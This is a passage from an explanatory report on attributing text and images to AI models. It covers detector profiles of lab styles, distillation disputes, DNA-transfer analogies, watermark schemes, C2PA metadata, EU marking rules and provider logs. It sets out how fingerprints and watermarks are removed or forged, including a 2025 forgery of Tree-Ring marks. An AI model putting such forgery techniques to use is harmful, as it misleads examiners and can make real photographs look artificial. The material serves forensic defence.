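The detectors also had to list the features behind each answer and quote examples. Desai and colleagues grouped these explanations into profiles of the three largest labs, and the best detectors largely agreed on them. GPT hedges its claims, often uses aphorisms and curly quotation marks, and leaves out the comma before the final "and" in a list. Claude treats opposing views fairly, uses dry humor, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés, mixes curly and straight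 quotation marks, and invents named sources in its news articles.

These explanations make the answers easier to question than a classifier's weights would, but they are less reliable than they look because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in its answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also gave detailed reasons, yet they found supposed GPT traits more often in other labs' texts than in GPT's own.

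An examiner therefore needs a check that does not depend on a language model's account of itself. Desai and colleagues used Burrows' Delta, a measure that literary scholars developed for disputed authorship. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation and layout in each model's texts. They then expressed each count as a z-score, its distance from the average of all the texts in standard deviations, so that rare and common features count equally. The distance between models A and B is the average difference over the n features:

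Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

In stories, news and opinion pieces alike, the nearest neighbour of every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was another model from the same lab. Simple word counts therefore capture at least some of the traces that the best detectors rely on, and anyone can verify those traces.

### What a list of candidates changes

The eight-family classifier and ATLAS worked on closed sets, while the detectors without a list of candidates faced an open set, so their scores measure different things. A random guess among eight candidates is right one time in eight, but a guess without a list is almost never right.

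Giving an examiner a list of candidates can raise their score even if their skill stays the same. In a separate experiment with human authors, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written each of 2,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. It was right 55.4 per cent of the time. When told to choose from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, it was right 76.1 per cent of the time on the same reviews. But some reviewers had opted out of the list, so choosing from it could give the right answer for at most 84.1 per cent of the reviews. For the other 16 per cent, following the instruction meant accusing the wrong person.

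A test on a closed set also doesn't show how a detector handles texts from other sources, as the test of AI writers illustrates. If Desai and colleagues had used only the 973 texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, they would have found that Claude Fable 5.2 made two mistakes and was right every time it answered "Anthropic". On the full collection, which adds 1,569 texts from the other eight labs, the answer "Anthropic" was right only 51 per cent of the time, and "OpenAI" only 39 per cent. The detector's answers to the first 973 texts are the same in both cases, so the fall in accuracy comes entirely from the added texts.

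Those percentages depend on the mixture of texts. Twenty-one of the 34 writers came from the smaller labs, and a larger share of the answers will be right if most of the texts an examiner sees come from the three largest. The detector's rate of giving each answer for each kind of source is more useful, because it does not depend on how many texts each lab contributes. Claude Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for 99 per cent of Anthropic's texts, none of OpenAI's or Google's, and 18 per cent of those from the other eight labs. That answer is therefore strong evidence against OpenAI and Google, but it is only about five times as likely for a text by Claude as for one from a smaller lab.

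## How traces pass to other models and how they are removed or forged

Some of the texts that a detector wrongly attributes to Anthropic may contain Claude's habits because the model that wrote them was trained on Claude's output. The examiner finds a genuine trace but names the wrong source, even though nobody has tampered with the text. DNA evidence has the same problem, because other people and objects can carry a person's DNA to a place that person never visited.

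### DNA carried by an ambulance crew

In 2012, investigators found the DNA of Lukis Anderson, 26, on the fingernails of Raveesh Kumra, a murdered California investor. Scientific American reports that the charge against him carried a possible death sentence. According to ABC Radio's *How Innocent Man’s DNA Was Found at Horrific California Murder Scene* (2016), Anderson spent five months in jail. But at the time of the murder he was in hospital, so drunk that staff checked on him every 15 minutes. Discover Magazine's *How Indirect DNA Transfer Is Challenging Forensics and Overturning Wrongful Convictions* explains that the paramedics who treated him went to Kumra's house hours later and used the same finger sensor on both men. Courts later convicted three other men.

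The laboratory had identified the DNA correctly, but it was a mistake to infer that Anderson had touched Kumra. Forensic scientists call it contamination when responders or examiners bring in the material, but indirect transfer also happens in daily life. According to *Indirect DNA Transfer and Forensic Implications*, a literature review, the first published study of secondary transfer judged it very unusual. Later researchers found a person's DNA on surfaces that someone else had touched between 40 minutes and five hours after shaking that person's hand. In an office experiment described in *Trace DNA Transfer in Co-Working Spaces*, samples taken after one worker's card had rubbed against another's desk also contained DNA from a third worker, who had played no part in the test.

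The knife-sheath study, *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, measured how an intermediary affects DNA transfer. An artificial hand carrying a known amount of DNA left an average of 0.72 billionths of a gram when it pressed the snap of the sheath. When it instead shook another hand, which then pressed the snap, only 0.20 billionths reached the snap. All ten DNA profiles from direct contact showed one person. After a handshake, five profiles were mixtures and five were too faint to analyse.

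From these results, the researchers estimated the probability of a profile showing only the suspect's DNA as 0.50 after direct contact and 0.067 after a handshake, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. The first estimate counts only three of the ten direct profiles; counting all ten would give a ratio of 11. In the murder case behind the experiment, the DNA was about 10²⁷ times more probable if it came from the defendant, who later pleaded guilty, than if it came from an unrelated person. Evidence of whose DNA it is can therefore be far stronger than evidence of how it got there. In the same way, the evidence that a text has Claude's habits can be far stronger than the evidence that Claude wrote it.

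### Kimi K3 and Claude's habits

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation, the training of one model on another's output, as a common and legitimate way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation is the proposed explanation for the most striking errors that Desai and colleagues found. Their three best detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. They attributed most of the texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, by xAI's Grok 4.7 and by two MiniMax models to GPT. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed most texts by Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, the two releases before K3, to Moonshot.

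Claude Fable 5.2, used as the detector, attributes 99 per cent of Claude's texts and at least 89 per cent of Kimi K3's to Anthropic. An attribution to Anthropic therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1, which makes it almost useless for telling Claude from Kimi K3.

A detector may also attribute a text to a well-known lab because it does not recognise the real one. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases in which detectors attributed open models' texts to Claude, since the detectors cited few of the traits that set Claude apart. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had already attributed 88 and 93 per cent of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2, to Claude, so attributing K3's texts to Claude as well adds little evidence.

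The traits themselves are better evidence. All three detectors flagged Claude's dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 also flagged endings that return to the opening, and Argon flagged spaced dashes and asides in brackets. The detectors flagged all of these traits far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. Desai and colleagues then counted features of style in the models' texts, without relying on the detectors' explanations, and found the same shifts.

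Evidence that Moonshot actually trained on Claude's output has to come from outside the texts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The accusation relied on account and network records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such records can show copying more directly than style can, but Anthropic is a competitor and published only a summary of them. The accusation also came before Kimi K3's release, and the exchanges were mainly about coding, reasoning, using software tools and interpreting images, whereas Desai and colleagues tested stories, news articles and opinion pieces.

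In July, the US official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Desai and colleagues cite a US advisory saying that Alibaba and MiniMax had distilled GPT-5, which would fit with their models being confused with GPT. The clearest evidence concerns xAI, because its founder, Elon Musk, testified in court that it had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

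However, the accusations do not always match the models' style. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, nearly four times as many as to Moonshot. Yet the detectors classified MiniMax's models as GPT, and the two Claude detectors found little or no trace of Claude's style in them. If the accusation is true, either a company can copy a model's coding skill without its prose style, or later training can hide that style.

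Kimi K3's sudden change of style makes it likely that the model picked up some of Claude's habits. The style alone cannot show whether those habits came from a deliberate campaign or from text Claude wrote that ended up on ordinary web pages.

### Models growing more alike

Web pages are a plausible route because so many now contain AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1 per cent of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 came from AI. A developer who trains on recent pages therefore trains partly on text from other companies' models, whether or not anyone intends it. The office experiment is a closer parallel than the ambulance, because the third worker's DNA was part of the background.

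Desai and colleagues also cite several studies from 2026 that found that models are becoming harder to tell apart. Different models' writing was very similar, their stories converged, and leading models from different companies shared a dense style that people find harder to read. A feature that every candidate model shares equally has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help identify which of them wrote a text, even if it is easy to see.

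Despite this convergence, the best detectors could still tell Anthropic, Google and OpenAI apart almost perfectly, so a few distinctive habits must remain. Convergence also cannot fully explain Kimi K3's shift towards Claude, which was still measurable after Desai and colleagues removed the shared dense style from their comparison. Since classifiers can usually tell a student model from its teacher, an examiner with reference samples from Kimi K3 could probably distinguish it from Claude.

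### How often removal and forgery succeed

Someone who wants to mislead an examiner can try to hide the true source or to incriminate another one. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested both aims, trying five attack strategies against 14 fingerprinting methods on pictures from 12 generators. They call the first aim removal, which succeeds if the detector attributes a picture to any wrong generator, and the second forgery, which succeeds only if the detector attributes it to the generator the attacker chose.

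The attackers had three levels of access. With full access, they knew everything about the fingerprint detector, as they would if its developers had published it. At the middle level, they knew only which generators were candidates and could get pictures from them. At the lowest level, they knew neither the detector nor the candidates. They had no access to a generator's inner workings at any level. The table shows how many methods the best available attack defeated at each rate.

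| Attacker's access | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the detector | Above 80% for 11 of 14 methods | Above 97% for 4 methods, 52–58% for 2, at most 26% for 8 |
| List of candidates only | Above 50% for 9 of 14 methods | At most 26% for any method |
| Neither | Above 50% for 6 of 14 methods | Not tested, since the attacker has no samples of the target |

Forgery without access to the detector was often little better than chance. If an attack removes the true fingerprint and the detector then picks one of the other 11 generators at random, it will pick the forger's target about 9 per cent of the time. But a rate of 26 per cent is clearly higher than that, and success varied by target. Pictures were generally easier to pass off as the work of diffusion models than of GANs, while GAN fingerprints were easier to remove.

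No method was both accurate and robust at every level of access. The most accurate one identified 98.5 per cent of untouched pictures, but attackers who knew only the candidates defeated it 78 per cent of the time. A method based on noise residuals, like the one Marra and colleagues used, identified only 66.7 per cent of untouched pictures, but no attack without full access defeated it more than 14 per cent of the time. On these figures, the most accurate method would identify about 22 per cent of pictures after such an attack, and the residual method about 58 per cent. An examiner who expects tampering might therefore do better with the residual method, although attackers with full access defeated both methods every time.

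For most of the attacks, Yao and Juarez counted a success if any of six versions worked on a picture, but an attacker without access to the detector would not know which version to use. All the pictures were small portraits from research models, so the exact success rates may not hold for current commercial generators. Yao and Juarez counted a fingerprint as removed if the detector named the wrong generator. They acknowledge that enough of the fingerprint may remain to show that an AI made the picture.

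Even ordinary editing could obscure the traces. Yao told the University of Edinburgh that it was "a real wake-up call" to see everyday edits do this, and warned that many methods might fail as soon as someone shares or edits a picture. The edits included JPEG compression, resizing and blurring, all too mild to notice. The warning is probably too broad for the newest methods, because Livne and colleagues' classifier lost accuracy only gradually under such edits after training on edited pictures.

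People can also forge a writing style. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate 565 Reddit users, then asked it who had written the imitations. It named the intended user for 45 per cent of those it knew well and could already recognise from their real comments, and for none of those it neither knew nor recognised. No human readers took part, so the study shows only that a model can mistake an imitation for the user's own writing.

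### Whether tampering leaves signs

Everyday surfaces usually carry DNA from several people, so finding none suggests that somebody cleaned the surface. Before the knife-sheath experiment, the researchers had to treat the sheath with ultraviolet light and cleaning solutions to remove its DNA.

Yao and Juarez suspect that removing a fingerprint from a picture also leaves detectable patterns, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence concerns watermarks. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six programs that remove watermarks from pictures. The detectors caught at least 99 per cent of the altered pictures, at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. In a stricter test of five of the programs, only one of 750 altered pictures had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection.

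In that study, however, the detectors were trained on examples from the same removal program they were meant to detect, and an examiner may not know which program someone used. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised conditions, a program could remove a watermark without leaving any sign. Current programs leave signs because they are imperfect, but later ones may not. A sign of removal also shows only that somebody altered the picture, not which model made it.

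To plant a carpet fibre, a forger must get it from the right carpet, which may require a visit that someone remembers. A forger of AI traces likewise needs samples from the target model, but anyone with a subscription can usually get them. The provider may keep a record of the request, but it is hard to find among millions of others. Someone who wants to blame a provider may not need to forge a fingerprint if they can get its model to produce the harmful item. The fingerprint is then genuine, and a false account of who requested the item misleads people.

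A forger can also alter many copies of a file, test each one against any public detector and publish the most successful, whereas a burglar usually wipes a door handle once and leaves. The examiner's main advantage is that altering one copy does not alter the others, so an earlier copy may survive in an email, a backup or a web archive.

### When nobody has tried to hide anything

In many routine cases, most of the material an examiner sees has probably never been altered to remove or forge traces. Examples include a company checking which model wrote its product descriptions, a researcher estimating how much web text each model produces, and a platform sorting spam by its likely source. In these cases, few people have any reason to disguise which model they used, and one wrong answer does little harm.

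The reply helps less as the share of attacked items grows. The most accurate method in Yao and Juarez's test was right on 98.5 per cent of untouched pictures and about 22 per cent of attacked ones. Its overall accuracy would still be nearly 98 per cent if one picture in 100 had been attacked, but about 60 per cent if half had been. Fraud, blackmail and political disinformation, where a wrong answer can do the most damage, are closer to the second situation because the person who made the item expects someone to investigate it.

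Signs of tampering are also harder to interpret when attacks are rare. If one picture in 1,000 has had its watermark removed, a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate will flag about ten untouched pictures for every altered one it catches.

The reply covers neither secondary transfer nor ordinary processing. A detector can mistake an unaltered text by Kimi K3 for one by Claude, and a social network may compress and resize every picture that people upload.

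### What an examiner can check

The checks depend on what may have gone wrong:

| Possible failure | Checks |
|---|---|
| Another model learned from the one named | Collect reference samples from models that may have learned from it, including recent releases, and measure how often the detector confuses them. |
| The detector names a familiar lab when unsure | Test it on models it does not know. Count the traits it cites in texts of known origin. |
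| Many models share the trait | Count it in other models' output from the same period, and give it little weight if it is common. |
| Ordinary editing weakened the trace | Look for an earlier copy. Put the reference samples through the same processing. |
| Someone removed the trace | Use several methods that rely on different features, and look for signs of removal. Do not treat a failed match as proof that the model was not the source. |
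| Someone forged the trace | See whether independent methods agree. Look for evidence outside the file, such as account records or earlier drafts. |

Using several methods makes an attacker's task harder, because a change that defeats one may not defeat another. But disagreement between methods is weak evidence of tampering. The most accurate method in Yao and Juarez's test is right so much more often than the residual method that the two must disagree on at least 32 per cent of untouched pictures. Even if tampering always made them disagree, a disagreement would be only about three times as likely for an altered picture as for an untouched one.

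## Watermarks, signed metadata and provider records

European Union law now requires most providers of generative AI to mark their output, so an examiner studying a recent text or picture may find a deliberate mark as well as accidental traces.

### A green list that changes with every token

Text watermarks make use of the step in which the program draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed giving a random set of "green" tokens a small advantage in that draw. In the simplest version, the program does this before every token:

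1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
3. It adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

At a temperature of 1, the probability of token i becomes

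pᵢ = exp(sᵢ + δgᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + δgⱼ)

where sᵢ is the model's own score for the token, and gᵢ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The lists depend on the previous token, so a word that is green in one place may be red in another, and readers see no pattern. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. They need neither the model nor the prompt, the two things an examiner most often lacks when comparing likelihoods.

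A 200-token text that nobody has marked should contain about 100 green tokens, just as 200 coin tosses should give about 100 heads. If a text has n tokens, G of them green, and the green list takes up a share γ of the vocabulary, the test score is

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

With 130 green tokens out of 200, z = 30 / √50 = 4.24. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score at least that high according to the bell curve, or about one in 75,000 according to the exact coin-toss odds. A text a quarter as long with the same share of green tokens would score only 2.12, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score at least that high.

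These odds are not a likelihood ratio, because they say nothing about how often marked text would produce such a count. If 65 per cent of the tokens in marked text are green on average, the ratio is

LR = (0.65 / 0.5)¹³⁰ × (0.35 / 0.5)⁷⁰ ≈ 9,300

Any other percentage would give a lower ratio. The count is therefore strong evidence of the watermark, but about ten times weaker than a reader might infer from "one in 90,000".

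### Choosing a token by tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, leaves the model's scores alone and changes only how the program makes the draw. Google DeepMind (2024) designed it to work with most text-generating models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of it, and traces the general idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The program takes these steps:

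1. It combines the last few tokens with a secret key, and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a row of random bits, one for each round of a tournament.
2. It draws candidates according to the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times.
3. It pairs the candidates. In the first round, a token whose first bit is 1 beats a token whose first bit is 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The second round uses the second bit, and so on.
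4. It outputs the winner of the last round.

A 30-round tournament would need more than a billion candidates, so the program calculates each token's chance of winning directly. To test a text, the examiner uses the key to work out each token's bits. The bits average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text.

In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the next word might be "overcast" or "grey". Suppose each has a probability of 1/2, and the tournament has a single round with two candidates. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises to 3/4. If the bits are reversed, its probability is 1/4, and if they are equal, it is 1/2. Averaged over all keys, its probability is still 1/2, so the watermark favours neither word in the long run. But the chosen word has a bit of 1 in 62.5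 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent without the watermark.

For any set of probabilities, one round gives

average bit = ½ + ¼(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

The sum Σᵢ pᵢ² is the probability that both candidates are the same token. If it is 1, the tournament cannot affect which token is chosen, and the average stays at 0.5.

Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word. If that word has a probability of 99 per cent and one alternative has the rest, the average bit is 0.505. With one round, reaching a z-score of 4.24 would take about 290 tokens if each were as open as the weather example, but about 180,000 if each were as predictable as "Mathematica". More rounds would reduce both numbers, but the predictable text would still hold far less signal.

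The green-list method has the same weakness. When a green word and a red word are equally likely, a bonus of 2 raises the green word's probability to 88 per cent. But if "Mathematica" is on the red list and the only alternative is green, "Mathematica" still has a probability of 93 per cent. A bonus large enough to change that would make the model get the title wrong.

So a deliberate mark is weak in the same kinds of text as an accidental trace. Anthropic lists exact facts, most code, and proofreading as examples. In proofreading, only the few words that Claude corrects can carry the mark. A translation can carry a full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even if a person wrote the entire original.

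### How well a text watermark works in practice

OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. At each step, the system prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, which average out to the original. The secret key selects one version, and the model makes a fresh random draw from it. If "overcast" and "grey" were equally likely, one version might give them 80 and 20 per cent and another 20 and 80. OpenAI says it wanted more control over the balance between how detectable the mark is and how much answers to the same prompt vary.

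OpenAI tested the method with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector caught from 42.2 per cent of the marked texts in Romanian to 69.0 per cent in Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for languages below 60 per cent, which raised their detection rates.

On the original figures, a detection has a likelihood ratio of about 42 in Romanian and 69 in Spanish. Both are useful but far below the 9,300 in the worked example, partly because a 1 per cent threshold counts much weaker scores as detections. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more marked texts.

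Neither company found that watermarking reduced quality. OpenAI reports that differences on its benchmarks were within the usual noise. Anthropic cites Google DeepMind's test on part of the traffic to Gemini, Google's assistant, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers. These results would be expected if the watermark changes only which of several acceptable words the model picks.

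### Marks in pictures and signed metadata

A provider can hide a watermark in the random noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture. The Tree-Ring method writes a secret pattern of rings into the frequencies of that noise. The rings affect the whole composition, but viewers cannot see them. To test a picture, an examiner approximately reverses the generation steps to estimate the starting noise, then measures how closely its frequencies match the rings.

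Google's SynthID for images uses two trained networks, one to add a faint signal to the pixels and another to recognise it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the signal survives a screenshot, even though taking one discards any information stored alongside the pixels. In a 2025 test by Google DeepMind, SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, had a detection rate of 99.72 per cent under the worst of the alterations tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The next best method reached 83.37 per cent.

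Signed metadata is information stored in the file beside the picture. Most providers follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which camera makers and news organisations also use. The program that makes the file writes a record of which tool made it and when, and adds a hash, a number calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The provider signs the record with a private key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.

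A valid signature is very strong evidence that the holder of the private key signed this exact file, since a forger would have to steal the key or break the cryptography. But a screenshot removes the signed metadata, and many websites and editing programs discard it even when no one means to remove it. OpenAI therefore puts both signed metadata and a watermark in its pictures. The watermark carries less information than the metadata, which can give a detailed history, but it is harder to lose.

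A valid signature can also prove less than people assume. If someone uploads a real photograph and asks Claude to convert it to another format, the new file may carry Claude's credential. Someone could also use a camera that signs its files to photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen. The signature would correctly show that the camera took the photograph, although an AI generated the scene.

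### The duty to mark and who had complied by December 2026

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act (*Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*), the output of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The law requires detection but not attribution, so a mark showing only that some AI had made a picture could satisfy it.

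The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market by then until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. The duty does not cover source code, short sequences of characters, or systems that only assist with standard editing. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

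The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, dated 10 June 2026, sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act's transparency rules. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories generally need at least two kinds of mark, but a watermark is enough for free-form text, and texts under 200 tokens need none. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector, so that nobody has to try each provider's tool in turn.

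OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026. Anthropic's first notice about marking text appeared on a help page on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), and a fuller explanation followed on 14 August. Kohli announced Google's public detector on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026), though Rijo says it opened the day before. The French company Mistral released its marking and detection tools on 2 December, the last day of the transition, and describes them in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*.

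The table shows the position in early December 2026. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Provider | Text watermark | Marks in files | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On for supported Claude models, worldwide | Signed metadata | Files: anyone. Text: approved organisations |
| OpenAI | On for ChatGPT in the EU; API customers can turn it on | Images: SynthID and signed metadata. Audio: SynthID. PDFs: signed metadata | Files: anyone. Text: approved research and similar institutions |
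| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | Images, video and audio: SynthID | Files: anyone who signs in |
| Mistral | Always on in its assistant, Vibe; off by default in the API and its developer platform | Signed metadata | Anyone |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermark support for models as old as Claude Opus 3. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes the temperature or similar settings. An examiner therefore needs to know which model someone may have used, and also when they used it, because a letter that Claude wrote in 2025 has no watermark.

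### Where the comparison with Locard breaks

Kirk held that physical evidence cannot be wholly absent, but a watermark can be, because it exists only if a company has written software to add it. A chisel, by contrast, scratches a drawer whether or not its maker wants it to. Text from Mistral's API has no watermark unless the customer asks for one. Claude's users cannot turn the watermark off, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* points out, but they can use another model.

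Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, make watermarks less reliable. The program that picks the tokens usually adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model can change that program to leave it out, though the text will still contain the model's unintended patterns. Mistral's tools let customers who run its software on their own computers add a watermark, but the customers choose the secret values and must store the keys. If a customer loses the keys, the old watermarks may become undetectable.

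Only someone with the key, or access to a detector, can test a text for Claude's watermark, whereas two experts can photograph the same shoe print and argue about it in court. Anthropic currently offers its text detector to approved organisations such as regulators, police, the media, researchers and educational institutions. A university could apply for access to test a student's essay, but students are not listed among those eligible.

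Providers have some reason for this restriction, since forgers could use an open detector to test altered copies until one passed. Cryptographers have built experimental text watermarks that anyone can check with a public key, which would let the student's expert repeat the test. These watermarks also require text that leaves the model enough choices of wording.

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence even in good conditions. On OpenAI's original figures, the detector missed the watermark in 31 per cent of marked Spanish texts and correctly found none in 99 per cent of unmarked ones. A negative result is therefore about three times as probable for an unmarked Spanish text as for a marked one. In Romanian, it is less than twice as probable. If the user was outside the EU, or used the API without turning the watermark on, a negative result is no evidence of whether OpenAI's model wrote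 the text. OpenAI's *Content provenance* also warns that its file checker does not detect other companies' AI.

Google's public detector recognises SynthID watermarks in files from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Apple will follow. Because these companies share the watermark, a positive result without further detail would show only that one of their tools had processed the file.

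Sometimes a detector can also identify the provider. A screenshot in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows the result "This media was made with Google AI". OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes a tool that recognises OpenAI's own SynthID marks. Claude's text watermark uses Anthropic's own key, so another company's version of SynthID-Text should not trigger Anthropic's detector. These results identify the provider but not the model version, so they are class characteristics.

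Vibe's watermark reveals even less about which model wrote a text. Mistral applies it to the output of almost all the models it hosts on Vibe, including those of other companies. An examiner who finds the watermark can attribute the text to Mistral's service, but another company may have made the model.

### The advantage of a keyed mark

These objections concern missing or ambiguous marks. When a detector does find a keyed text watermark, the examiner can calculate a false positive rate without a collection of reference samples, which accidental traces do not allow. The key is random and unrelated to the writer, so in the worked example a novelist and a student writing in a second language have the same one-in-90,000 chance of reaching the score by accident. The same is true of an AI model unknown to the examiner, provided that it has not learned from marked text.

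A keyed text watermark avoids the open-set problem that caused errors on DALL·E 3 pictures in Livne and colleagues' program. The test checks whether the key's pattern appears in the text more often than chance would predict, so it doesn't need a list of other possible generators.

The calculation is only valid if the tokens are separate pieces of evidence. An unmarked ten-token slogan has a 17 per cent chance of containing at least seven green tokens. If it contains seven and someone repeats it 20 times, the detector counts 140 green tokens out of 200, which gives a z-score of 5.66 even though the text has no watermark. A detector can prevent this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

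False alarms also add up over repeated tests. An agency that checked a million unmarked texts at a threshold of 4.24 would expect about 11 of them. Mistral warns that its detector may flag unmarked text and may flag an entire document when a model wrote only part of it.

Image detectors that rely on trained networks offer less certainty because their developers have to measure the false positive rate on unmarked pictures. Google says on its information page that its detector can, very rarely, flag a file that nobody watermarked, but it gives no rate. At the 0.1 per cent false positive rate used in the test of SynthID-O, a detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked files. The real rate for Google's detector may be much lower, but an examiner cannot say what it is.

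Secondary transfer can affect watermarks too. Experiments have shown that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can inherit a detectable trace of the watermark. This could help a provider that suspects a competitor of distilling its model, since a keyed signal is harder to dismiss as coincidence than a similar writing style. But an examiner who finds a faint trace of Claude's watermark in a large collection of text may be looking at the output of a different model trained on Claude's text.

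### Damaged and forged marks

Text watermarks usually survive copying and pasting because the signal is in the choice of words. Anthropic expects light editing to leave part of the mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. OpenAI says that substantial paraphrasing and translation can also make its text watermark undetectable, and that heavy cropping and compression can do the same to its image watermark. People might make any of these changes for ordinary reasons, so a weakened watermark does not show that someone meant to hide the content's origin.

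A forged watermark can do more harm than a missing one, because it can make a real photograph look artificial. In 2025, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum forged Tree-Ring and other watermarks that providers hide in a diffusion model's starting noise. They could add the watermark to a real photograph or to a new AI picture of their choice. They needed only an unrelated image generator and one picture carrying the target's watermark, without access to the provider's key or model. The same approach could remove a watermark.

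The result undermines the simple argument that a secret key prevents forgery. Without the key, the researchers could not read the mark, but they could still copy it. The false positive rate does not cover this case because it measures chance matches, not deliberate ones. The experiment did not test SynthID, which uses a different kind of signal, so it does not show that the marks now on most commercial pictures are equally easy to copy.

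C2PA signatures are much harder to forge than watermarks, as long as the provider keeps its private key safe. But a forger who wants people to doubt a real photograph can strip its camera's signature and add a false watermark. An examiner would then find a watermark and no metadata, just as in a screenshot of a watermarked AI picture. The original camera file, if the photographer still has it, would be better evidence than the watermark or the missing metadata.

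A person can get a genuine watermark on someone else's text without forging anything. Someone who wants to discredit a Romanian author could ask Claude to translate one of their articles and publish the translation. The detector would correctly indicate that Claude chose the words. Anthropic says the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

### Records at both ends of the request

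Anthropic and OpenAI both say their marks contain nothing about the user. An investigator needs records from outside the text to connect it to an account. These records are the closest AI output comes to Locard's two-way exchange, because the request may leave an entry on the provider's servers and the answer may leave files on the user's device.

A full log entry would record the account, the time, the model version, the prompt and the answer. If the entry contains the questioned letter word for word, and the letter is 300 words of original prose, coincidence is hardly possible. The entry also identifies the exact model, which the best frontier detector did for only about one text in ten. From the prompt, an examiner can tell whether the model composed the letter, translated it or only corrected a few commas, which neither a watermark nor writing style can establish.

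A provider's log entry does not prove who was at the keyboard, or that the person who received the text published it. The provider controls the log and may have an interest in the case, so a court might want evidence that nobody altered the log. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence, because the user may have had another account or used another company's model, or the provider may have deleted the conversation.

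Files on the device can fill some of these gaps. A browser may keep the address and time of a conversation, and a downloads folder may hold the original picture with its signed metadata. Successive drafts can show whether text was added all at once or over several days. If someone ran an open-weight model at home, there is no provider log, but the device has to store the model. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, and the program that runs it may keep a history. The user can delete all of this, and on a shared computer the examiner still has to work out who did what.

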